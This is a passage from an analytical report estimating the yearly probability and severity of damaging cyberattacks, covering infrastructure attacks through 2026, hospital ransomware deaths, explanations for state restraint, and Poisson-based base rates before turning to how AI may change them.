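| Attack | Actor | Physical effect | People affected | Duration and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–2010 | US and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it | Destroyed about 1,000 uranium centrifuges | None outside the plant | Iran replaced the machines within months |
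| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | Russian military intelligence | Blackout in several regions | About 230,000 | Up to six hours; crews restored power by hand |
| Kyiv substation, December 2016 | Russian military intelligence | Loss of about a fifth of the city's power | Part of Kyiv | About an hour; crews restored power by hand |
| Triton, Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | A Russian state research institute, according to the US Treasury | Two emergency shutdowns | No injuries | Operators restarted the plant |
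| Ukrainian substation, October 2022 | Russian military intelligence | Power cut during a missile attack | Unknown | Unknown |
| Irish village water scheme, December 2023 | Anti-Israel hackers | Pumping stopped | 180 homes | Two days |
| Muleshoe, Texas, January 2024 | A pro-Russian group | Water tank overflowed | Nobody lost water | Under an hour; staff took manual control |
| Lviv heating, January 2024 | Unconfirmed; Russia is the main suspect | Heating failed in freezing weather | More than 600 apartment buildings | About two days |
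| Norwegian dam, April 2025 | Pro-Russian hackers, according to Norway's security service | A valve released extra water | None | Four hours |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Russia; investigators disagree about which agency | Lost contact with wind and solar sites; a turbine affected at a small heat plant | No blackout | Wind and solar sites kept generating |
| Caracas, January 2026 | US | Blackout, partly from bombs or hacking or both | Parts of the city | Minutes in most places, up to three days in some |
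| US water systems, July 2026 | Probably Iran | Lost pressure, some flooding | Small towns, briefly | Mostly hours; staff took manual control |
| British generator, July 2026 | Iran-linked hackers, according to the press | Generator shut down | Nobody lost power | Four days, according to the press |

Probably none of these reached even the $1 billion step of the severity ladder. Stuxnet is the only one known to have destroyed a large amount of heavy machinery. Germany's cybersecurity agency reported in 2014 that hackers had badly damaged a furnace at a steel mill, but it never named the mill, so outsiders can't check the report.

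Ranking attacks by the number of people affected can mislead because it ignores how long each outage lasted. ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian blackout of 2015 affected more than 230,000 people. Even if all of them had no power for the full six hours, the total was about 1.4 million person-hours. The attack in Lviv left 600 buildings without heat for two days in January. If each building housed a hundred people, that was about 2.9 million person-hours, so the Lviv attack may well have been more harmful, though it is much less famous.

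Triton is the most worrying near miss. It tampered with equipment designed to shut a plant down before an explosion or a release of toxic gas. The equipment detected a fault and stopped the plant, which led the owners to discover the intrusion. If it had failed without any sign, the plant would have kept running normally but had no protection in the next emergency.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

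Five of the thirteen attacks in the table date from 2025 or 2026. Those entries need the closest checking because news reports of the attacks often mixed what governments had confirmed with what anonymous officials or the hackers had said.

On 29 December 2025, in severe winter weather, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to nearly 500,000 people. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attacks disrupted communications but did not interrupt electricity or heat. The Polish government (2026) said there was "no blackout or other negative consequences", but the digital affairs minister called it "very close to a blackout", according to The Record's *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia*. A minister whose government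 has just repelled an attack has some reason to stress how close it came to succeeding, but the attack still belongs on a list of near misses.

In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026), Poland's cyber emergency team, published an account of a parallel attack on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 residents. This one affected a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. The investigation took more than three months, and the public learned the details more than seven months after the attack, so any count of recent physical attacks is probably too low.

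The American water attacks began on 26 July 2026. Stengle and Tucker's *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (2026) reports that hackers targeted more than 30 systems in Minnesota. The state counted a system as affected if investigators found malicious activity, whether or not anyone lost water. The national count then rose for weeks. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported attacks in at least seven states on 30 July, and CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reported attacks in at least a dozen a week later. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) gives the federal cybersecurity agency's figure of more than 100 exposed systems in July, which is less than one in a thousand of the country's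 roughly 152,000 public water systems.

The effects were small. Utilities told the FBI about lost pressure and flooding, and CISA, the cybersecurity agency, reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Braham, a Minnesota town of 1,700 people, asked residents to save water for a few hours. According to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, staff restarted the plant in 90 minutes, and nobody lost service because the water tower usually holds two days' supply. Plymouth, with 80,000 residents, found compromised equipment at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping sites, but its water levels and quality didn't change.

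Iran was probably responsible for the attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) attributes this assessment to several US officials, although the FBI and EPA did not name a culprit in their notice. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* adds that CyberAv3ngers, a group with suspected links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, has claimed the attacks. The claim adds little evidence, since such groups exaggerate their attacks to get attention.

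The evidence for the British case is weaker. The government confirmed a cyber incident at a small generator. The claims that the shutdown lasted four days and that Iran was involved come from newspapers, and The Irish Times (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre apparently received no reports of outages from regulated power stations. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, called the generator "tiny" and said that nobody lost power, according to The Jerusalem Post. He did not say who was responsible. An analyst can count this as one confirmed attack with a physical effect of unknown length, but the government has not said that Iran shut down a British power plant.

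The blackout in Caracas on 3 January 2026, during the American raid to capture Nicolás Maduro, is difficult for another reason. President Trump credited it to "a certain expertise we have", which experts quoted in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) took to mean hacking. SecurityWeek reports that unnamed officials later told The New York Times that hacking caused the blackout. But Venezuela's state electricity company said the attack had severely damaged two substations, according to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks harm from military strikes, and hacking alone seldom causes such damage.

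The timing suggests that both accounts are partly right. SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro's capture substantiated* relays reporting that American hackers restored most of the city's power within minutes, while some neighbourhoods near the base where US forces seized Maduro went without power for up to three days. Hacking plausibly caused the short, wide outage and explosives the long, local one. If so, counting the whole event as a three-day cyber blackout would overstate what the hackers did.

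### Deaths

Researchers can estimate deaths from cyberattacks by comparing death rates, which gives a total without identifying the people who died, or by investigating whether an attack contributed to a particular person's death. Adding the two counts would be a mistake, because some deaths could be in both.

The best statistical evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay of the University of Minnesota. They matched a list of ransomware attacks on American hospitals to the records of Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They looked at patients who were already in the hospital when an attack began. Including patients who arrived later would have skewed the comparison, because ambulances avoid a hospital in trouble and the patients who still arrive may be more or less sick than usual.

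About 3 in 100 such patients normally die in hospital, compared with about 4 in 100 during an attack. McGlave and her colleagues estimate that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021, or roughly seven to eleven a year. The range is wide because few hospitals suffered attacks and most patients survive even during an attack. The estimate leaves out younger patients and anyone whose ambulance had to drive further.

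Those diversions can seriously affect other hospitals. After ransomware hit the San Diego hospital group Scripps Health in 2021, Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two nearby emergency departments that had not been attacked. Ambulance arrivals there rose by 35%, and confirmed strokes rose from 22 in the four weeks before the attack to 47 during it. Abboud and colleagues (2024) found that, among people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. But the two hospitals saw only 38 cardiac arrests of any kind during the attack, so a handful of patients account for the drop.

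By contrast, Ghafur and colleagues (2019), who put WannaCry's cost to English hospitals at £5.9 million, found no increase in deaths at infected hospitals, although admissions there fell by about 6%. The disruption lasted about a week, and they could have missed a small increase in deaths. Still, the worm affected about a third of England's hospital trusts without causing hundreds of deaths.

Officials have linked very few deaths to cyberattacks. In 2020, a woman died after ransomware at Düsseldorf's university hospital forced her ambulance to go to another city. German prosecutors considered a homicide case but decided they couldn't show that the delay had caused her death. In Alabama, a mother sued a hospital over the death of her baby, who was born during a 2019 attack, and the hospital denied responsibility. In the clearest case, ransomware disrupted Synnovis, a company that processes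 blood tests for several London hospitals, in June 2024. A year later, King's College Hospital said that a long wait for a blood result had been one of several factors in a patient's death.

Hackers would have to attack many hospitals at once to cause the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If an attack kills one extra patient in every hundred, killing 1,000 would require attacks on hospitals with 100,000 patients in them at the time. American hospitals have about 900,000 beds, so hackers would have to disable more than a tenth of the country's hospital capacity at once. This may overstate the difficulty, because an attack that large would leave fewer unaffected hospitals nearby to take patients.

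Even very large blackouts have tended to kill tens or hundreds of people. Most of Venezuela lost power in March 2019, and RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* cites reports of 26 deaths as hospitals struggled to keep equipment running. Most experts blamed a fire and years of neglect, although Maduro blamed American hackers. In Texas, officials counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, which cut power to more than four million homes, some for days. Killing thousands would probably take a longer outage, worse weather, or an attack on something more dangerous than the grid, such as the Saudi plant.

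### Why states haven't done more

A few governments employ thousands of skilled hackers and have had decades to do worse than cut power for six hours. There are four main explanations for why they haven't, and a forecast depends more on which one is right than on the exact number of incidents in the table.

One explanation is that sabotage by hacking is a poor weapon. The political scientist Thomas Rid, in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), argued that no cyberattack had yet been an act of war in the usual sense and that hacking is a new way to spy, sabotage and subvert. Erik Gartzke, in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), pointed out that the damage is usually temporary. The victim repairs its systems and closes the hole, so the attacker gains nothing lasting unless it uses the disruption for something else, such as an invasion. Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), added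 that hackers must trade off speed, intensity and control. NotPetya's effects were intense, but its makers lost control of it and it spread to Russian companies too.

Writing for the Modern War Institute, Aybars Tuncdogan of King's College London describes a cyber operation as more like attrition than the step-by-step progression planners tend to picture, from finding a weakness to causing the damage. Each success reveals new obstacles that force the team to study the target again, and a single detection can undo months of progress. A state that hasn't done this work before a war has to do it while fighting, when defenders are looking for intruders.

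Another explanation is that physical force works better. A hacker who opens a circuit breaker cuts power only until someone closes it, but a missile that destroys a large transformer may leave a utility waiting months for a replacement. A state with missiles in range has little reason to spend a year hacking into the grid's control systems.

Fear of retaliation could also explain the record. A government that blacked out an American or Chinese city could not be sure of staying anonymous and could expect a response, possibly a military one. On this view, states could do much more damage than they have but choose not to.

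The last possibility is that states are saving their best options for a war. The strongest evidence is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that has entered American power, water, transport and communications networks and stayed there quietly. In February 2024, US agencies said the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. Many of these networks hold little worth stealing, so the agencies concluded that the group wanted to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that officials worry about a crisis such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Using the access would reveal it, which is a good reason not to use it in peacetime.

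Peacetime evidence can't separate these explanations, because they all predict few serious attacks. Their predictions differ once a war starts.

| Explanation | Prediction for open war | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking is slow, weak or hard to control | Many attempts, few large effects | Repeated, long-lasting damage from hacking alone |
| Force works better | States bomb what they can reach and hack what they can't | Heavy reliance on hacking by a state with missiles in range |
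| Retaliation deters | A sharp rise in severe attacks between countries already bombing each other | Continued small effects between such countries |
| States are saving capabilities | Severe attacks in the first hours or days | A long war in which they never appear |

### Ukraine since 2022

Russia was well placed to show what hacking can do in a war. It had already used cyberattacks to cause two blackouts in Ukraine, and after February 2022 it had little left to fear from Ukrainian retaliation online.

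Russia did save an attack for the start of the invasion. About an hour beforehand, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and a German company lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, but the attack didn't cause a blackout. In April 2022, Ukrainian defenders stopped an attack on the grid that, according to a Ukrainian official, would have cut power to two million people. The substation attack in October succeeded, but its separate effect is hard to identify because missiles were hitting power stations across the country that day.

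The most disruptive attack of the war came in December 2023, when hackers shut down Kyivstar, a mobile operator with 24 million customers, for several days. They had been inside its network for months. Kyivstar's owner expected to lose about $95 million in revenue, a tenth of the lowest step on the severity ladder. That figure excludes customers' losses.

Bombing has done far more harm than any cyberattack. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* reports that strikes on Ukraine's energy system tripled in the latest year of the war and nearly collapsed the grid.

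This is evidence against the idea that fear of retaliation held Russia back, at least in Ukraine. After more than four years, it is also hard to believe that Russia is still saving its best attack. The record fits two other explanations, that destructive cyberattacks are difficult and that physical force works better. These are hard to tell apart here, because a state with plenty of missiles might have stopped trying to hack the grid. But Russian hackers kept trying and the results stayed small, so difficulty must be at least part of the explanation.

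Ukraine may also be an unusually hard target. Its utilities had years of practice after 2015, their crews knew how to run substations by hand, and Western companies and governments helped defend them. The difficulty of attacking a power grid can also change over time. The hackers spent at least six months inside Ukrainian networks before the 2015 blackout, while the security firm Mandiant estimated that they may have developed the October 2022 attack in as little as two months.

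The attack on Poland also fits poorly with deterrence. Poland belongs to NATO and is not at war with Russia, so fear of retaliation should have protected it better than it protected Ukraine. Hackers with apparent links to Russian intelligence still attacked its energy system in midwinter. If the minister was right about how close they came to causing a blackout, Polish defences or the hackers' own mistakes prevented it, and Russian restraint had little to do with it.

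### The conflicts of 2026

Years of preparation made cyber operations useful in the American and Israeli attack on Iran at the end of February. The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* reports that American hackers were among the "first movers". *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) describes how Israel had watched Tehran through hacked traffic cameras and phone networks, which helped it find and kill Iran's supreme leader. About four hours into the attack, Iran cut off most of its own internet. Uren suspects that this kind of shutdown limits the value of hacking in any war, because victims are more likely to disconnect when the hacking works well.

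Like the blackout in Caracas, this supports the view that states save their access to hacked systems for a war. The hackers in Caracas also seem to have had more control than one would expect from Maschmeyer's argument, since they could turn the power back on. But both operations supported a military attack that did the serious damage, which is roughly what Gartzke predicted. Axios notes that Venezuela's electricity system was exceptionally fragile, so success there is weak evidence that hackers could do the same to grids in richer countries.

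Iran's own performance is the more useful test, because it had reasons to hit back at two very different enemies. Tuncdogan accepts that Iran may have avoided a spectacular attack on the United States because American deaths could have turned public opinion in favour of a wider war. But that can't explain why Iranian hacking had little visible effect in Israel. The two countries were already firing missiles at each other, so a blackout in Tel Aviv would hardly have been an escalation. He concludes that such cyberattacks were too slow and too hard to carry out at short notice.

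His argument has a gap, because Iran's weak hacking could have causes other than difficulty. Iran could reach Israel with missiles and may have preferred them because they were more effective, which would explain its weak hacking there equally well. Iran has no missiles that can reach the American mainland, according to CSIS, but fear of retaliation could explain its restraint there. Difficulty does have the advantage of being a single explanation for both cases.

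The water attacks in July help to decide between them. By then at least some of Iran's hackers were willing to disrupt American infrastructure, though CSIS doubts that the country's leaders gave the order. They chose poorly protected equipment at small utilities and caused a few hours of trouble. CSIS describes the attacks as quick and opportunistic, the kind a group can manage in the middle of a war, which makes it less likely that the hackers had a way into something more important and held back to avoid escalation. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, told NPR that he couldn't recall so many simultaneous targets "with operational impact", so the campaign was new in how many targets it affected at once, though not in how severely it affected them.

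Israel bombed Iran's cyber warfare headquarters, according to The Soufan Center (2026), and the war had badly damaged Iran's communications. An attacker without such damage might do better, which weakens any conclusion drawn from Iran.

Together, the wars suggest that cyberattacks have had small effects mainly because larger effects are hard to achieve, and that states prefer to use force where they can. Fear of retaliation still seems important between the strongest states. China and the United States probably have the best access to each other's infrastructure, but they have never fought a war in which they could use it. Russia's operations in Ukraine and Iran's in Minnesota do not show what Volt Typhoon could do.

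### What the explanations mean for a base rate

If cyberattacks have rarely caused catastrophic harm because attackers chose to hold back, that could change in a day, since they could decide otherwise, but if the reason is that such attacks are difficult, it will change only as they become easier.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each year there is a 2% chance of a war in which one great power uses all its access to another's infrastructure. If restraint explains the lack of attacks costing $100 billion so far, such a war might bring a 50% chance of one, or 1% a year overall. If difficulty explains it, the chance in a war might be only 1%, or 0.02% a year overall. The estimates differ by a factor of fifty, but twenty years of peace without such an attack would not show which is right. If restraint is the explanation, the yearly probability would also jump from 1% to 50% as soon as the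 war began.

The Iranian campaigns suggest that the number of attacks and their severity depend on different things. The Irish Times reports a US allegation that CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 devices in a 2023 campaign. In July 2026 alone, hackers targeted more than 100 water systems. The two counts aren't quite comparable, but attacks clearly became more frequent once a war gave the hackers a motive. The attacks hardly became more severe, though. CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* says Iranian hackers got into a small dam near New York City in 2013 with minimal effect, and in 2026 they were still causing mostly brief problems at small utilities.

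An analyst should therefore estimate separate rates for peace and war rather than average quiet years with violent ones. The analyst should also sort near misses by why they did little damage. SolarWinds did little because the hackers wanted information, so different orders could have made it much worse. The April 2022 attack on the Ukrainian grid did little because defenders stopped it, which different orders would not have changed.

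Deterrence also works only on those who have something to lose. A criminal gang or a lone extremist may not fear a military response, so their main obstacle to a serious attack on infrastructure is not knowing how to carry one out. Making such attacks easier would therefore affect the risk from these attackers more than any change in relations between states.

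## Turning few or no events into a yearly probability

Since 2009, two data-damaging worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, have each cost at least $1 billion. Halstead and Righetti use this count to estimate that such a worm has about a 13% chance of striking each year, and that the expected damage is on the order of $1 billion a year. Such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions when the count is only two, and even more when it is one or zero.

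### From a count to a probability

Two worms in the 16 years from 2009 to 2025 is a rate of 0.125 a year, or about 13%. The calculations below treat both 2009 and 2025 as full years, which gives 17 years and a rate of 0.118.

The usual way to turn such a rate into a probability is the Poisson model. It assumes that attacks arrive at random, at a constant average rate of λ a year, and that one attack doesn't change the chance of another. The chance of exactly k attacks in T years is then

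(λT)^k × e^(−λT) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The chance of a year without attacks is e^(−λ), so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). With a rate of 0.118, that is 11%. The probability is slightly lower than the rate because some years would have more than one attack. The difference hardly matters for rare events, but a rate of one attack a year gives only a 63% chance of an attack in any given year.

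Two attacks in 17 years are consistent with a wide range of rates. The standard 95% interval is 0.014 to 0.42 attacks a year, or a 1.4% to 35% chance of at least one attack in a given year. At the lowest of these rates, there would be only a 2.5% chance of two or more attacks in 17 years, and at the highest, a 2.5% chance of two or fewer. The interval accounts for random variation but not for errors in the damage estimates. WannaCry may have cost only about $1 billion. If it cost $900 million, it would no longer count, leaving one attack and halving the estimated rate.

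To estimate expected damage, Halstead and Righetti use $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. The $11 billion total averages about $650 million a year over 17 years, with about 91% of it from NotPetya.

### The choice of years

The same calculation gives very different results for attacks costing at least $10 billion, depending on which years and cost estimates an analyst accepts. Johansmeyer's dataset has ten such attacks since 1998, but only one since 2009, NotPetya.

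| Period | Attacks of at least $10 billion | Rate per year | Yearly chance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2025, published figures | 10 | 0.36 | 30% | 16%–48% |
| 1998–2025, NotPetya only | 1 | 0.036 | 3.5% | 0.1%–18% |
| 2007–2025, published figures | 3 | 0.16 | 15% | 3%–37% |
| 2009–2025 | 1 | 0.059 | 6% | 0.1%–28% |

If the published figures are right, the rate is unlikely to have stayed constant. If ten attacks were scattered at random over 28 years, the chance of one or none falling in the last 17 would be about 1 in 700. Either the rate fell sharply after 2008 or the early figures are inflated, and both explanations support using the lower rate.

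But starting in 2009 leaves out Storm Worm in 2007 and Conficker in 2008. Moving the start back by two years nearly triples the rate. Halstead and Righetti chose 2009 because they found no reliable evidence on the damage from earlier worms, which is a good reason. A start date should rest on a reason like that, or on a known change in how attacks work. An analyst who picks a start date because a quiet period follows will get a rate that is too low.

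A survey offers a rough check on the 6%. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) how likely a worm costing at least $10 billion was in 2026 if AI didn't improve further. Their results imply a median answer of about 12% from the experts and 5% from the superforecasters. The respondents had read an early version of the same report, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be otherwise.

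### A loss that has never happened

No attack in the 28 years cost $100 billion, so an analyst has to ask how high the rate could be before 28 years without one became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5%, setting e^(−28λ) equal to 0.05 gives a rate, λ, of 0.107, or about 11% a year.

Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. After n years without an event, the upper 95% limit on the yearly rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a drug trial suffered, with n as the number of patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make such side effects look more common than they are, because it gives an upper limit and not a best estimate. The 95% level is a convention, and *Statistical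 design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. For 28 years without an event, the limit is 5.7% at 80% confidence and 16% at 99%.

A single best estimate requires a prior, which is a judgement of how plausible each possible rate was before anyone looked at the record. The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, is a common choice for people who don't want to favour any particular rate. For the Poisson model it makes the plausibility of a rate proportional to 1/√λ. After k attacks in T years, the average of the updated rates is

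(k + ½) / T

With no attacks in 28 years, the estimate is 0.5/28, or about 1.8% a year. In effect, the prior adds half an attack to the record. Another common prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, adds a whole attack and doubles the estimate to 3.6%. The data don't show which prior is better.

The gap between 1.8% and 11% reflects ignorance, because 28 years without such an attack fit a wide range of low rates.

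| True yearly rate | Chance of 28 years without an attack |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 1.8% | 61% |
| 1% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

The rule of three gives roughly the highest rate consistent with this evidence, while the Jeffreys estimate averages over all possible rates, weighted by how well each fits the evidence. If the record contained 100 such attacks, the two figures would differ by less than a fifth.

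A 1.8% yearly chance of losing $100 billion adds $1.8 billion a year to the expected harm, almost three times the $650 million a year from the two recorded worms. An 11% chance adds $11 billion. Most of the expected harm could therefore come from a kind of attack that has never happened, and the historical record only loosely limits how likely such an attack is.

### Counting near misses

WannaCry stopped encrypting computers once a security researcher registered the meaningless web address that served as its kill switch. Until then, infections had been doubling about every 1.2 hours and had reached 230,000. Halstead and Righetti calculate that eight more hours at that pace would have meant 24 million infections and $210 billion of damage. With about thirteen hours instead of eight, WannaCry would have reached every computer that could have been vulnerable without a patch and caused $3.9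 trillion of damage.

They consider the larger figures too high, for good reasons. A worm slows down as it runs out of new machines to infect, and defenders disconnect and patch their systems. A company may also have to stop work once a tenth of its computers are infected, so infecting the rest adds less damage.

They also extrapolate from NotPetya in two ways. Ukraine's finance minister claimed that the attack cost his country 0.5% of its output, and the same share of world output would be $408 billion. A Ukrainian official reported that it destroyed 5% of the country's computers, and replacing 5% of the world's computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion. Halstead and Righetti give $25 billion for the second estimate, but 5% of their two billion computers is 100 million. They also cite three Lloyd's scenarios from 2019 for a similar worm, with losses of $85 billion to $193 billion. They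 conclude that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms could have cost on the order of $100 billion, which is reasonable, though none of the methods is reliable on its own.

An analyst can count a near miss as a fraction of an event, equal to the chance that the attack would have reached a given severity if some details had been different. If WannaCry and NotPetya each had a 15% chance of costing $100 billion, together they count as 0.3 of an attack, or 1.1% a year over 28 years. At 5% each the rate is 0.4%, and at 50% each it is 3.6%. An analyst shouldn't also add the half attack from the Jeffreys prior, because the prior stands in for information that the near misses now partly supply.

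The fractions should probably be small. The security firm Kryptos Logic estimated that the kill switch prevented 14 million to 16 million infections and reinfections. At about $2,600 per infected computer, the average in the Lloyd's scenarios, those would have cost around $40 billion. Losses would probably have reached $100 billion only with a further change, such as an exploit for which no patch existed. NotPetya is a different sort of near miss, because a worse outcome depended more on its makers' decisions than on luck. They aimed it at Ukraine and had it use EternalBlue only to spread within networks, but a simple change would have let it spread between networks as well.

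Data from the insurance modelling firm CyberCube are also evidence against large fractions. Laux and Bole, in *Economy shows resilience to recent cyber attacks*, report that CyberCube recorded more than 100 events with catastrophic potential in six years. Seven of them caused losses of at least a few percent of cyber insurance premiums, and only NotPetya caused losses of 10% or more. If each event had a 10% chance of causing a loss that large, the expected number would have been at least ten. Laux and Bole still consider much larger losses plausible. They suggest that NotPetya would have been worse if it had exploited an unpatched vulnerability, been intended to damage Western companies, or targeted a more heavily insured part of the American economy. CyberCube sells catastrophe models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but all three changes are realistic.

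A more basic objection is that people easily imagine how a lucky escape could have gone wrong, but seldom subtract the damage caused by bad luck. Maersk had both kinds of luck with NotPetya. The worm got into the company because a single computer in its Ukrainian operation had the M.E.Doc accounting program. Maersk then came close to losing all its data, but a backup server in Ghana survived because of a power cut there shortly before. An analyst who imagines the attack without the power cut should also imagine it without that one computer in Ukraine.

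Suppose NotPetya and WannaCry each had a 50% chance of reaching $10 billion. Counting each as half an attack gives one attack since 2009, the same total as counting only NotPetya, which did reach $10 billion. Counting NotPetya in full and adding half an attack for WannaCry would instead raise the rate from 5.9% to 8.8%. No attack has reached $100 billion, so at that threshold including near misses can only raise the estimate. The estimate should surely be above zero, but how far above depends on the probability someone assigns to each near miss.

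### Other ways the estimate goes wrong

The Poisson model assumes that attacks are independent, but WannaCry and NotPetya came about six weeks apart and used the same leaked exploits. Two worms striking at random times in 17 years would come that close together only about 1.5% of the time. Treating the leak as one event that led to two attacks is more realistic, and it lowers the chance of a bad year from 11% to 6% but doubles the average loss in a bad year from $5.5 billion to $11 billion. The expected damage doesn't change, but a government or insurer would have to prepare for a worse year. The early worms were clustered too, with five in 2003 alone, so the intervals above are probably too narrow. A war could also bring several severe attacks at once.

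Defences also change. WannaCry didn't affect Windows 10, as far as Microsoft knew, and Halstead and Righetti think attackers would now need to combine three or four exploits to do what EternalBlue did alone. Both points suggest a lower rate than in 2017. But in a preliminary analysis of a Google database, they found about four exploits of comparable power in use between 2020 and 2024, and about five in 2025. If the rate had been constant, the chance of five or more of those nine falling in the last year would be less than 1%. Better detection could explain some of the increase.

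The most recent evidence also casts doubt on a constant rate. Reuters' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms. Most reported a dramatic rise in breaches in October, and many put it between 30% and 100%. But a rise in ordinary breaches needn't mean an equal rise in $10 billion attacks. Some other indicators for 2026 are weaker evidence. Stevenson cites a 32% rise in attempted attacks on the average organisation, but also a specialist's warning that many of the attempts were automated scans.

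Secret incidents make the count too low. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. The same questions apply here, and the answers depend on severity. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of people report no burglaries with one where only 10% do. The first is much better evidence that burglary is rare. A $100 billion attack would be almost impossible to hide, so the absence of one is strong evidence that such attacks are rare. A $1 billion loss spread over thousands of small firms might never attract a published estimate. If the count missed a third of the attacks of that size since 2009, the true total would be nine instead of six, and the estimated yearly chance would rise from 30% to 41%.

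Those six are WannaCry, NotPetya, MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CDK and Jaguar Land Rover. The list leaves out the CrowdStrike outage because it wasn't an attack. Counting only worms reduces the yearly chance from 30% to 11%, while adding the Equifax breach to the six, though it harmed mainly one company, raises the chance from 30% to 34%. Each category can be right for some purpose, but an analyst who chooses one after seeing the data can push the estimate up or down.

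Analysts are most tempted to change what they count after a dramatic event. In October 2026, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to Reuters. Like the Equifax breach, the theft belongs only in a count that includes single-company losses, and the analyst would then have to search earlier years for similar thefts. Similarly, an analyst who counts the CrowdStrike outage would have to consider the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026. Willard (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*, reports projected insured losses of $100 million to $1 billion. If insurance covers 10% to 30% of such losses, the total cost could be about $300 million to $10 billion. The best protection is to fix the category, severity and years before counting, then show how much the answer changes with other reasonable choices.

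### Yearly probability at each severity

The first two rows of the table use widespread attacks from 2009 to 2025. The last column repeats the calculation with Johansmeyer's published figures, which start in 1998, again leaving out CrowdStrike and adding Jaguar Land Rover.

The yearly probability of a $100 billion attack is about 1.1% based on the near misses and 1.8% using the Jeffreys prior. A third estimate, 0.6%, starts from the 6% chance of a $10 billion attack and assumes a tail index of 1, which makes a loss ten times as large a tenth as likely. A working figure of 1% is therefore reasonable. The rule of three gives an upper limit, but the record doesn't provide a lower one.

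For $1 trillion, the rule of three would again give an upper limit of 11% a year, but such an attack must be rarer than one costing $100 billion, so the table instead divides the figure in the $100 billion row by ten. This is the weakest estimate because it extrapolates far beyond any recorded loss. Halstead and Righetti put the worst damage from a worm today at roughly $150 billion, so a $1 trillion loss would probably require another kind of attack.

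| Loss of at least | Attacks, 2009–2025 | Yearly probability | Range | Using published figures from 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 6 | 30% | 12%–54% | 54% |
| $10 billion | 1 | 6% | 0.1%–28% | 30% |
| $100 billion | 0 | About 1% | Near 0%–11% | – |
| $1 trillion | 0 | About 0.1% | Near 0%–1% | – |

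## Adjusting the historical rate for what AI changes

The 6% yearly chance of a $10 billion attack is based on years in which AI gave attackers little help. The right factor to multiply that rate by depends on which attackers AI helps, and with what, so an analyst should split the rate into parts before adjusting it.

### The parts of the rate

The expected harm per year from one kind of attack is

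willing attackers × share who are capable × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same split, but combines the first two parts into a single count of attackers. Because the parts are multiplied together, expected harm would about triple if AI raised each of the five by 25%. But if one part is close to zero and AI can't change it, raising the others adds little expected harm.

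Willingness to attack is probably the hardest factor for AI to change, at least for states. Former NSA director Paul Nakasone told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that states know the risks of attacking the US directly, and a better model doesn't remove those risks. Many individuals were willing to release worms before 2005, when it was easy, so they now seem to lack capability, which AI can change a great deal. AI agents can also work on many targets at once, which raises the number of attempts.

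The damage from a successful attack depends mostly on how many organisations run the same software and how fast they recover. Axios' *The Big One* (2026) argues that AI could turn manageable intrusions into large crises just by speeding up the tools attackers already have. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, expects the big attack to hit one industry or a few valuable targets. That would resemble the attack on Change Healthcare more than NotPetya.

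### Worms and the single obstacle

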